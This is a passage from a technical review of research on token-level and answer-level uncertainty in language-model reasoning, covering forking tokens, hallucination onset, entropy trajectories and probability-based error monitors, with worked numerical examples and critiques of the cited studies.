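Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found such tokens by restarting GPT-3.5 from every position in its own answers. The model wrote a base answer, choosing the most likely token each time. At each position in that answer, the researchers took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model write 30 continuations from each. Gemini 1.5 Flash extracted the final answers.

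The result at each position is an outcome distribution, the chance of each final answer given the text so far:

$$o_t(a)=\sum_w p_t(w)\,o_{t,w}(a).$$

Here $p_t(w)$ is the probability of token $w$, and $o_{t,w}(a)$ is the chance that the model ends with answer $a$ after writing $w$. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and lead to the right answer 90% and 20% of the time. The chance of a right answer is 0.62 before the choice and 0.9 if the model picks the first candidate.

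To find sudden changes, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the answer. A change-point model divides the series of distances into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of a jump at every token. Analysing one answer takes about a million tokens, so they tested only about 30 questions per task.

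| Task | Answers with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 30% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27% |
| StoryCloze (stories with two possible endings) | 7% |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin through several flips) | 0% |

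Many of the LastLetter changes occur only when the model writes the answer itself, so they give no early warning. In one HotpotQA answer, the change came much earlier. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrongly identified an actress born on 19 June 1972 as Mia Sara. From then on, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer.

Some forks occur at tokens that look trivial. In a GSM8K answer about electricity use, the most likely outcome was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket and $504 if it wrote "by". *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three similar examples from Llama 3.2 3B, in which a comma, a full stop or the word "The" begins a solution that omits part of the problem. These examples are weaker evidence because they compare single continuations, and the alternative continuations come from a model with altered internal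 activations.

Estimates from thirty continuations are also quite noisy. If an answer's true chance is 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. *Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up method that uses less compute, relies on the observation that with many more samples the outcome distribution becomes smooth except for sharp changes at a few forks.

### Uncertain tokens and consequential tokens

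*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses "forking token" in another sense, to mean any of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, whether or not they change the answer. The two definitions can classify the same token differently, as three invented steps show. Each step has two candidate tokens, and the question has two possible answers.

| Step | Token probabilities | Chance of a right answer after each | Token entropy | Average fall in answer entropy |
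|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Visible fork | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Quiet fork | 0.95, 0.05 | 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Answer entropy is the entropy of the outcome distribution. When the software samples from the model's own distribution, the average fall in answer entropy at a step can't exceed the token entropy at that step, because a token can't carry more information about the answer than it contains in total. The fall can be much smaller, as when the model is choosing between synonyms.

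A similar limit applies to the token in the text. If it has probability $p$, the outcome distribution before the choice is a mixture of the outcomes after that token and after all the others, so

$$o_{\text{chosen}}(a)-o_t(a)=(1-p)\big(o_{\text{chosen}}(a)-o_{\text{others}}(a)\big).$$

The difference in the last bracket has absolute value at most 1, so choosing the token changes the chance of any answer by at most $1-p$. For example, choosing a token with probability 0.99 changes that chance by at most one percentage point.

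At the quiet fork, the likely token raises the chance of a right answer by only 5 percentage points, while the unlikely token lowers it by 95. The unlikely token has a log-probability of −3.0, but an entropy-only monitor such as ShED-HD does not receive that value.

Small risks of an unlucky draw can add up over an answer. If there is a 2% chance at each of 80 tokens of switching to a path with very different outcomes, only 20% of answers avoid every such switch. Bigelow and colleagues estimated this survival rate for each base answer, and the task averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.33. (Their printed formula subtracts the product of the risks from one, which would give values close to 1. The reported values fit the product of the chances of avoiding each switch.)

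They also checked whether forks were just improbable tokens. A token's log-probability had a slight positive correlation with the log of its change-point probability, and many of the most likely forks had high token probabilities. This can be consistent with the $1-p$ limit. In a physics answer, the outcome distribution collapsed when the model wrote the 9 in "9.8 m/s²". The 9 had a probability of 54%, against 29% for an 8, so it could have shifted an answer's probability by up to 46 percentage points. For tokens with probabilities closer to 1, an apparent fork must come partly from sampling noise, from how the method weights continuations, or from a change point placed a few tokens away from the real fork.

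*Cliff Tokens* (2026) examines tokens that trigger failures in mathematical reasoning. Across seven models, these tokens tend to have higher entropy than ordinary ones. But in the Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 4B, most of them are still the model's first choice, so HALT's rank feature would be zero for those tokens, as it is for any other first-choice token.

Most of the tokens a model is uncertain about have little to do with the course of its reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most planning tokens are among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's", which has high entropy but almost no effect on meaning. Its method uses entropy only to find candidate tokens, then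 tests their effect by substituting tokens and sampling continuations. The most common low-probability tokens in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) include "Okay", "Alright" and "Just".

Layout also creates uncertainty. In incorrect answers to competition mathematics problems, *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) finds high entropy right after paragraph breaks and near-zero entropy at a typical position. Breaks make up 2% to 3% of positions, but among the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, 18% to 35% are within two tokens of a break. The excess is smaller than it looks, because up to 10% to 15% of all tokens would be that close to a break. The paper concludes that every paragraph boundary is a forking point, but high entropy alone doesn't establish that the choice of token there affects the answer.

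### The first token of an error

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) measured how detectable each token was within errors that annotators had already marked. They used RAGTruth responses by four open models: Mistral 7B and the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Each model's responses contained between 1,395 and 1,953 marked passages. They recomputed each model's token distributions for its own responses, then grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the passage.

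For each position in the marked passages, they calculated how well a signal separated the tokens at that position from tokens outside the passages. They focused on the first nine positions because the median passage had six to eight tokens. The AUROCs were similar in all four models.

| Position in the marked passage | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Close to 0.8 | Close to 0.8 |
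| Later tokens | Slightly above 0.5 | Slightly above 0.5 |

The other signals, including the probability of the token in the text and the variance of the logits, also had AUROCs only slightly above 0.5 on later tokens. Even these scores may be too high, because Snel and Oh reversed any signal whose average AUROC over all positions was below 0.5. The advantage of the first token also appeared when they compared tokens within a single response, but its size varied greatly between responses.

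These figures help explain why token-level detectors can look weak overall. If the first token of a seven-token passage has an AUROC of 0.8 and the other six have 0.52, the AUROC for all seven together is the average, 0.56. Itkin found an AUROC of about 0.55 for entropy and log-probability on the same dataset, although with TinyLlama's probabilities.

Other studies report higher entropy where reasoning errors occur. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) finds that average entropy at critical positions is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, in four models and seven tasks. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) describes entropy spikes at the start of hallucinations in models that also process images, but the evidence is individual cases.

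The first token of a marked passage may stand out partly because annotators tend to mark whole phrases, and the opening of a phrase is usually less predictable than the rest, whether or not the phrase is true. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated tokens with correct tokens at matching positions in the response, and left out the first token of each response because its probabilities are unusual. They did not compare the start of a false name or number with the start of a correct one. That comparison would show how much of the 0.8 comes from falsehood.

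### How an error makes its continuation likely

Snel and Oh call the later tokens "conditional" because the model generates them with the beginning of the error already in its context. Each probability measures how well a token fits the preceding text, including any mistakes in it. In the earlier example, a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.3 as the capital of Australia. Once "Sydney" is in the text, the dozen tokens of "which lies on the coast of New South Wales" may each have a probability near 0.9, which would leave "Sydney" as the only improbable token in the false claim.

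The same thing happened in the Mia Sara answer. The outcome distribution had already collapsed before the model made its second false claim, that she had appeared in the film.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested how much the text already written determines the final answer. They added a vector to the internal activations of Llama 3.2 3B to push it towards a chosen answer, starting at different tokens. In one problem about profit and loss, the push often produced the right answer, a 3% profit, until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, after which the success rate fell to nearly zero. Across token positions, the success rate correlated with the answer's original probability (0.57, with both on logarithmic scales). The experiment covered only four examples.

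Hidden states also carried information about the coming outcome. Zur and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the outcome distribution at each token from the hidden states there. On ten algebra problems, the prediction error was 0.11 with Llama's own states and 0.19 with those of Gemma 2 2B reading the same text, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Both errors may be low partly because the test held out token positions, and neighbouring positions often have almost the same outcome distribution. This would help both models, so the gap between them still suggests that Llama's states contain something about its future answer that another model can't recover as easily from the text.

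Low entropy after an error is less evident at the scale of paragraphs. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's mathematical reasoning at paragraph breaks. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and humans checked its labels. More than 85% of the transitions from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the text. Average entropy rose sharply at these transitions and stayed higher in later invalid segments than in valid ones.

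Both findings can be true, because the remaining tokens of a false name can be almost certain while the paragraphs built on it contain many new uncertain choices. However, segment averages are biased upward in short segments, because the tokens after a paragraph break are often uncertain and make up a larger share of a short segment. If the opening token has an entropy of 2 and every other token has 0.1, a ten-token segment averages 0.29 and a hundred-token segment 0.12. Dividing by segment length, as Zhu and colleagues did, doesn't remove this effect.

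They also restarted the model from the last valid segment before each failure. For more than 20% of failed answers, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer, so the text up to that point still allowed a correct answer. For the rest, a wrong answer may already have been nearly certain, or the model may have needed more attempts.

### Committed and persistent failures

If a wrong path is fixed early, the first part of a reasoning trace might be the best place to look for signs of failure. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tested this with prefixes of 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They computed five measurements at each token:

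- top-K entropy;
- the margin between the two most likely tokens;
- the negative log-probability of the most likely token;
- the number of tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.9;
- the share of the top-K tokens whose probability is at least 90% of the highest one.

The researchers took the average and maximum of each over the prefix, then used the resulting ten features in a logistic regression to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They scored it by PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate, which differs between models and benchmarks, so values are comparable only within one model and benchmark.

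Thoria and colleagues define the commitment point as the prefix length with the highest PR-AUC, if it beats the full trace. They call the failures "committed" if such a point exists and "persistent" if the full trace is most informative. A committed case is "strong" if the 95% confidence interval for the gain excludes zero, and "weak" otherwise. They removed the text after the final-answer marker to limit the influence of answer length.

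The models included four Qwen3.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main benchmarks covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. The researchers had the top 200 log-probabilities from the open models but only the top 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini. The table shows PR-AUC for a strong committed case, a weak committed case and a persistent case, in that order.

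| Tokens used | Gemma 4 31B, programming | Qwen3.5 2B, science | GPT-4o, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 128 | 0.420 | 0.449 | 0.376 |
| First 256 | 0.430 | 0.451 | 0.462 |
| First 400 | 0.383 | 0.498 | 0.490 |
| First 512 | 0.381 | 0.521 | 0.516 |
| First 1,024 | 0.374 | 0.432 | 0.537 |
| First 2,048 | 0.374 | 0.452 | 0.545 |
| Full trace | 0.374 | 0.438 | 0.545 |

Of the 23 configurations, 14 were committed and nine were persistent. Gemma on competition mathematics counts as four configurations because the researchers split its problems by difficulty. In the committed configurations, stopping at the commitment point produced a pooled gain of only 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020).

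The paper reports a positive gain in all 14 committed configurations as a successful prediction, with a p-value of 0.00006. But committed configurations have a positive gain by definition. Choosing the best of several prefixes also makes some gain likely by chance. Qwen3.5 2B on school mathematics counts as committed with a gain of 0.005, although the confidence interval runs from −0.036 to +0.045. The strong cases are better evidence, but the paper classes only two of the 20 model-benchmark pairs as strong: Gemma on programming and Gemini on competition mathematics.

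A falling curve also doesn't show that later tokens are uninformative. The full trace includes every prefix, so an ideal monitor could ignore the later tokens and do at least as well as it would on any prefix. These ten features can't ignore later tokens, because their averages dilute an early spike as the text grows and their maxima may come from a later, harmless spike. The strong cases therefore support monitors that can weight positions differently, but not necessarily monitors that use the order of neighbouring tokens, since none of the ten features depends on token order within a prefix.

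Thoria and colleagues also did not observe commitment directly. They found one prefix length for a whole set of questions, whereas Bigelow and colleagues locate changes in individual answers by resampling. Thoria and colleagues sampled 15 complete answers per question for three models on the science benchmark. Adding token probabilities to agreement between these samples raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for the committed model, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two persistent ones. The theory predicts the largest gain for the committed model, because agreement should be a poor guide if the model repeats the same wrong answer. The confidence intervals for individual models include zero, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

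### Probability margins after "Thus" and "so"

Uncertainty can also be low after ordinary changes in an argument's direction. In *RelayGen*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) measured the margin in Qwen3-32B's reasoning on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They averaged it from words such as "wait", "but" and "therefore" to the end of the sentence.

Margins were higher after "Thus", which often introduces a conclusion or summary. They were not consistently higher after "so", which has a similar meaning, and were sometimes lower. The effect also depends on the model and on details such as capitalization and punctuation.

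Song and colleagues used these differences to let a smaller model take over in easy passages. They fed 160 of the large model's reasoning traces through the small one and kept only the words from their original list after which the small model's margin was above average. When Qwen3-1.7B took over after these words, the pair solved 68.3% of the competition problems, compared with 60.0% when it took over after every word on the list. The margins give some indication of which passages are easy to continue.

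High confidence at the end of a response is poor evidence that the answer is correct, because the reasoning may have already settled the answer. In one test, Qwen3-32B did the reasoning and the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the final response. Only one of 728 answers differed from what the large model gave by itself, so the reasoning had almost completely determined the answers, including the wrong ones. A monitor that averages over every token gives the uninformative final text the same weight per token as the reasoning.

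### A remembered spike or a maximum

A monitor that marks individual tokens can use memory to carry a warning from the first token of an error to the ordinary-looking tokens after it. Itkin's finding that true token order helps to locate errors is consistent with this. Even the simplified GRU from the ten-token example would still hold about a quarter of a spike six tokens later.

Judging a response as a whole may not require any of this. The maximum entropy reflects a spike wherever it occurs, and lower values afterwards can't reduce it. In Chen and colleagues' shuffling tests, the maximum entropy did almost as well as a signal that also compared neighbouring steps.

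The maximum is less reliable in long responses, however. An AUROC of 0.8 for the first token of an error means that, on average, about 20% of ordinary tokens have higher entropy than that token. In a response with 150 ordinary tokens, about 30 would exceed it, so the highest peak will often be a harmless choice of wording. An order-free score can reduce this problem by using more than one token. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, confidence separated reasoning traces best when calculated from the least likely 10% of tokens. WEPR, by Moslonka and colleagues, combined averages and maxima and also worked well on short answers.

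To improve on such scores, a sequence monitor would have to use the tokens around a spike to tell harmful spikes from harmless ones. Two invented answers show the information available to it:

| Answer | Entropy at each token | Mean | Maximum | Mean after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm after the peak | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.54 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Uncertain after the peak | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.54 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

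Only the order of these entropies distinguishes the two answers, and a recurrent network can use that order to separate them. It is less clear which answer it should flag. Snel and Oh's results suggest that an error can look like the first answer, but a correct name whose opening token was hard to predict can look the same. Zhu and colleagues found more uncertainty after errors, which favours flagging the second answer, at least over longer stretches of text.

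A direct test would compare right and wrong responses whose largest spikes are about the same height, and check whether the tokens after the spike still help to tell them apart. If they don't, the spike's height already captures what the spike can contribute to a single verdict on the response.

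## Uncertainty across whole reasoning chains

A model's uncertainty about its answer can change from one written reasoning step to the next. Answer entropy tracks this directly, but measuring it requires sampling extra completions at every step. A monitor that uses ordinary log-probabilities can compute token entropy but not answer entropy, and findings about one don't automatically apply to the other.

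### Chains whose answer entropy never rises

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B write one reasoning chain for each of 300 GSM8K problems. After each step, Zhao sampled five short completions, extracted their final answers and computed the entropy of those answers. A chain counts as monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 between steps. The entropy doesn't have to fall, so a chain is monotone even if all its completions give the same wrong answer at every step.

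Of the 300 chains, 221 were monotone, and 152 of these reached the right answer. The model solved 189 problems in all, so 37 of the other 79 chains also reached the right answer.

| Chains | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy never rises | 221 | 152 | 68.8% |
| Answer entropy rises at least once | 79 | 37 | 46.8% |
| All | 300 | 189 | 63.0% |

(At one point the paper gives 42 as the number of correct chains with a rise, but 42 is the number of wrong ones.)

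The odds of a right answer are 152 to 69 for monotone chains and 37 to 42 for chains with a rise in entropy, an odds ratio of 2.5. The base rate across all chains is 63.0% right answers. Knowing that a chain is monotone raises the expected accuracy by only 5.8 points, while knowing that it has a rise lowers it by 16.2. The gain for monotone chains equals the share of chains with a rise times the accuracy gap between the groups, here 0.263 × 21.9. A test that passes three quarters of all chains therefore can't improve much on the base rate. As an error detector, it catches 42 of the 111 wrong answers and has an AUROC of 0.59.

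Signals that take much less compute came close to this or did better. The average log-probability of the tokens in the first step, which needs no extra sampling, had a correlation of 0.17 with correctness, compared with 0.20 for monotonicity. Zhao also sampled three full solutions per problem and kept the 221 problems on which they agreed most. Accuracy on those was 70.6%, and this method used about 830 tokens per problem, compared with an estimated 1,500 for the entropy method.

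Entropy estimated from five samples is also noisy. One differing answer among the five raises it from 0 to 0.50. If a model would give the same answer 90% of the time after each of two steps, all five samples from a step agree on that answer 59% of the time. In 24% of cases the first five agree and the next five don't, so the entropy appears to rise although the model's probabilities haven't changed. Longer chains have more steps where this can happen. Of chains with up to three steps, 81% were monotone, compared with 65% of those with six or more. Zhao adjusted for length and still found a correlation of 0.18 between monotonicity and correctness, so length doesn't explain the whole effect.

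Zhao also reports that confidence calculated from token log-probabilities becomes less well calibrated as a chain goes on, with the error growing from 0.19 at the first step to 0.31 at the eighth. The increase may be mostly due to which chains are long enough to have later steps, rather than to the steps themselves. At most 42 of the 300 chains had an eighth step. If long chains come mostly from hard problems, their accuracy will be lower, and because the confidence values hardly vary, they will fit these chains worse.

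### The size of the drop, and a replication

The total drop in answer entropy, from the first measurement to the last, did not predict correctness in the 300-problem test. The correlation between the two was −0.06 (p = 0.31), and wrong chains had a larger average drop than correct ones (0.68 against 0.59). Zhao attributes this to some chains converging quickly on a wrong answer. Easy problems may also contribute, because answer entropy that starts near zero cannot drop much.

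In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) preregistered an analysis plan and repeated the experiment with four models on all of GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in both studies. The last column gives the correlation between the total drop and correctness.

| Run | Monotone chains | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, others | Total drop |
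|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, 300 GSM8K problems | 74% | 63.0% | 68.8% | 46.8% | −0.06 |
| Zhao, full GSM8K | 68% | 89.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% | Not reported |
| Cochran, full GSM8K | 56% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 79.2% | −0.02 |
| Zhao, MATH-500 | 27% | 39.4% | 63.7% | 30.4% | Not reported |
| Cochran, MATH-500 | 15% | 50.5% | 74.0% | 46.5% | +0.41 |

The first row is an outlier. If a model solves 89.5% of a benchmark, its accuracy on a random 300 of those problems would almost never be as low as 63%, so that run must have differed in some other way. Three more runs of 300 problems gave accuracy gaps of 5 to 14 points instead of 22. On the full GSM8K set, monotone chains exceed the base rate by about 4 points in both studies. On MATH-500 they exceed it by about 24 points, but few chains there are monotone.

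The accuracy gap also appeared in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on both benchmarks. It could not be measured usefully in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on a larger model's output to write long reasoning, because only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K chains and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 chains were monotone. Counting the rises worked better than checking whether there were any. More rises went with lower accuracy in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, with correlations from −0.11 to −0.34.

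The null result for the total drop held for Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K but not for the other six combinations of model and dataset, where the correlation reached 0.46. Cochran suspected that a 600-token limit had caused the correlation by cutting off chains on hard problems before their entropy could fall. But raising the limit for Qwen on MATH-500 reduced the share of cut-off chains from 36% to 3% and did not weaken the correlation.

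The entropy after the last step, which ignores the earlier values, had a higher AUROC than the monotonicity test in all eight combinations and than the number of rises in seven. Part of this advantage is circular, because Cochran used the same last five samples to compute the final entropy and to choose the model's answer by majority vote. When Cochran rescored 100 MATH-500 problems using the answer in the chain itself, the AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.70, still above 0.66 for the number of rises and 0.54 for the monotonicity test. Even with answer entropy available, most of the useful information was in its value at the end of the chain.

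### When a fall in answer entropy is progress

Entropy has the same value whether a model is 90% sure of the right answer or of a wrong one. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state what must hold for a fall in answer entropy to count as progress. Let $\pi_k$ be the chance of a right answer given the first $k$ steps of reasoning, and $A_k$ the answer entropy at that point. The assumption is that, at every step where the entropy can fall,

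$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{k-1}}\;\middle|\;A_k<A_{k-1}\right]\ge\varepsilon_k>0 .$$

Reasoning steps that make the model more certain must, on average, raise the log-probability of the correct answer. The average is taken over questions and the reasoning the model might write, so individual steps may still lower that probability.

The first case in the table is the paper's counterexample, and the second is an invented case in which the assumption holds. Each case has two possible answers and two next steps that the model is equally likely to write.

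| | Chance of right answer before | After either step | Answer entropy before | After either step | Average log gain when entropy falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption fails | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 or 0.33 | −0.51 |
| Assumption holds | 0.7 | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 or 0.69 | +0.25 |

In the first case, the entropy always falls by the same amount, so the fall cannot be used to tell which answer the model has settled on. In the second case, the entropy falls when the model moves towards the right answer and rises when the model moves away from it.

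The assumption also implies that a step that fails to lower answer entropy is a bad sign, which fits the lower accuracy of Zhao's chains with rises in entropy. The chance of a right answer before a step is the average of the chances after each step the model might write, weighted by the steps' probabilities. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of that chance can't rise on average. If it rises on average over steps that lower the entropy, it must fall on average over the rest.

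That finding doesn't establish the assumption, because differences in question difficulty could also explain it. Easy questions can produce low, flat entropy and right answers, and hard ones can produce fluctuating entropy and wrong answers, even if no single fall in entropy brings the model closer to the truth. Separating the two explanations requires measurements within a chain.

### What sixteen models showed

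Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled 16 completions at regular points in each chain and correlated the answer entropy with the negative log-probability of the right answer, because estimating the average gain at every step would have taken too much computation. A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to become more likely as the model's uncertainty falls. They tested sixteen open-weight models, including six pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on school mathematics, science questions and competition algebra.

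| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | Algebra, base | Algebra, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Across all four datasets, the tuned version had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The researchers also tested the effect of training more directly by fine-tuning the base version of Gemma 2 2B on worked GSM8K solutions. Its correlation on new problems rose from negative to positive. Training on correct reasoning can apparently create a positive correlation, but the two Qwen base models already had one on GSM8K, so this kind of fine-tuning isn't the only source.

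The lowest correlation, −0.77 on algebra, came from a DeepSeek reasoning model that scored 0.80 on GSM8K. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute weak results on algebra to problems beyond the models' abilities. Their scoring rules may also explain the result, because they limited generation to 600 tokens and counted every unreadable output as the same "null" answer. If all 16 completions run out of tokens before stating an answer, the entropy is zero even though none of them gives the right answer. In Cochran's sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, a DeepSeek model of the same kind finished only 40% of its chains within 600 tokens. Base models often ramble or ignore the answer format, so the same rule may have lowered some of their correlations too.

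In another test, the researchers scrambled the words of the reasoning before sampling completions, and the correlations for four models fell from between 0.52 and 0.80 to around zero. Unlike shuffling a trajectory, scrambling the words makes the text unreadable to the language model, so the result isn't evidence about whether a monitor needs the order of the probabilities.

### Token entropy on the known answer

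In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) used token entropy to approximate uncertainty about the answer. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote solutions to competition problems. After each step, Guo gave a separate model, Qwen3-8B, the question, the reasoning so far and the known correct answer, then averaged the token entropy over the answer's tokens.

On average, this entropy fell over the course of correct solutions. In subjects where the models did poorly, it stayed flat or rose in wrong solutions. In easier subjects, it could also fall in wrong solutions, but it remained higher than in correct ones. The curves are averages over many problems, stretched or compressed to a common number of steps, so they don't show how well the measure would distinguish individual correct answers from wrong ones. A monitor couldn't use the measure as it stands, because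 computing it requires the correct answer.

Guo also measured the log-probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to the correct answer. It didn't differ consistently between correct and incorrect solutions, and it was often higher in the incorrect ones. It should have risen more in correct solutions if falling entropy meant that the reasoning was closing in on the correct answer. So the entropy curves may reflect something like the difficulty of the problem or how orderly the solution is, rather than information about the correct answer.

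### Predictability that rises anyway

A fall in token entropy is even harder to interpret, because it often happens regardless of the task. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tracked the branching factor, which turns average token entropy into an effective number of choices per token:

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t\right).$$

An average entropy of 0.69 corresponds to two equally likely choices. In a long text that the model wrote itself, the branching factor is almost the same as perplexity.

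The branching factor usually declined as models wrote, in tasks ranging from exam questions to news and stories. It declined even when the prompt was a string of random characters with no problem to solve. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped at the replacement and then fell again as the model added its own text. The decline thus comes largely from the model conditioning on its own earlier output. The branching factor did not fall at every token, and new information could raise it, as when a simulated environment reported that part of a plan had failed.

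Instruction tuning and related training lowered the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token, throughout the response, typically two- to fivefold. At the start of a response, it fell from about 12 to 1.2 in some models. Reasoning models had a lower branching factor than ordinary tuned models even at the same position, so their longer outputs don't account for the difference.

A monitor that treats falling token entropy as a sign of success would therefore be relying on a pattern found in most text. Suppose entropy typically falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in a model's correct answers, and in one wrong answer it falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Both fall by 0.3, so the monitor can only detect the difference by comparing entropy with its usual level at the same position. Ettifouri and colleagues' monitor makes this kind of comparison using position-matched reference windows. A recurrent network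 could learn the usual curve from its training data, but it would have to learn a new one for a model with different tuning. Low entropy late in a trace is also weak evidence of the commitment to an answer that Thoria and colleagues looked for. In an agent's run, a sudden rise in entropy may just mean that a tool has returned something unexpected.

### Rewarding falls in token entropy

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, turned falls in token entropy into a training reward. They had noticed that correct reasoning by several models contained more and larger falls than incorrect reasoning. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces the answers that earn a high reward, each correct answer earned a bonus in proportion to

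$$\frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max(H_{t-1}-H_t-0.01,\;0)}{\log(T+1)},$$

where $T$ is the length of the reasoning. Wrong answers earned no bonus. A second phase of training rewarded correct answers that were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

The sum includes only falls in entropy. Entropies of 1.2, 0.95, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2 contain falls totalling 1.0, while 0.2, 1.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.2 contain falls totalling 2.0, even though they end where they began. So the bonus favours repeated rises and falls over a steady decline. Zhao's test penalises rises in answer entropy, which is a different measure, so the two results don't contradict each other.

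With this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 68.4% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 64.2% after standard reinforcement learning, and its responses were a quarter shorter. The 68.4% comes from the best of four runs, and the average across all four was 66.1%. The training also changed the signal on GSM8K. A fall of more than 0.5 counts as large.

| Stage | Accuracy | Large falls per 100 tokens | Mean token entropy |
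|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.6% | 6.5 | 0.58 |
| After rewarding falls | 88.1% | 12.8 | 0.49 |
| After rewarding shorter answers | 88.6% | 14.2 | 0.52 |

A monitor built before this training to flag any response with fewer than nine large falls per 100 tokens would flag the original model's average response and pass the trained model's, although accuracy rose by only four points. Giving the bonus only to correct answers doesn't prevent this. The model writes its response before the answer is checked, so training probably increases sharp falls in wrong answers too. The paper doesn't report separate figures for right and wrong answers after training, so it doesn't show whether the falls still distinguish them.

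Jiang and colleagues checked whether the model was inflating its entropy in order to lower it again. They found that total rises and total falls in entropy stayed about equal and that changes of direction became rarer, from 1,013 per response after standard training to 610. Neither result is good evidence against this kind of inflation. Total rises minus total falls always equals the last entropy minus the first, which is a few nats at most, while the falls in one response add up to well over a hundred. The ratio of rises to falls would therefore be close to 1 however much the model inflated its entropy. Changes of direction became rarer mainly because the responses became shorter. Divided by average response length, they went from 0.44 to 0.46 per token. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the training did more than teach the model to produce the signal.

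Cochran similarly warns that a model trained to make answer entropy fall smoothly would pass the monotonicity test without becoming more reliable. The Gemma fine-tuning experiment strengthened the link between entropy and correctness, but it trained the model on correct solutions and never rewarded low entropy. After training that does reward an entropy pattern, a monitor's old AUROC no longer applies, and its developers would need newly labelled answers from the trained model to check whether the pattern still separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

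## Experiments separating content from confidence

A monitor that receives only token probabilities may still be able to infer a good deal about the text they came from. Suppose a person answers a quiz question with "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The content of that answer could refer to:

- its meaning, a claim about which city is the capital;
- its traits, such as topic, task, length and author, here a short geography answer by a human writer;
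- its truth, which in this case is that the claim is false.

The matrix of probabilities contains no words, so a trajectory monitor has no direct access to meaning. It can infer some traits of the text because probabilities vary with topic and author. It can detect falsehood only to the extent that the language model's confidence depends on whether its claims are true. If the wrong answers in a dataset also differ from the right ones in length or author, a monitor can get a high AUROC from those traits alone.

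### NeuralConf's single series of numbers

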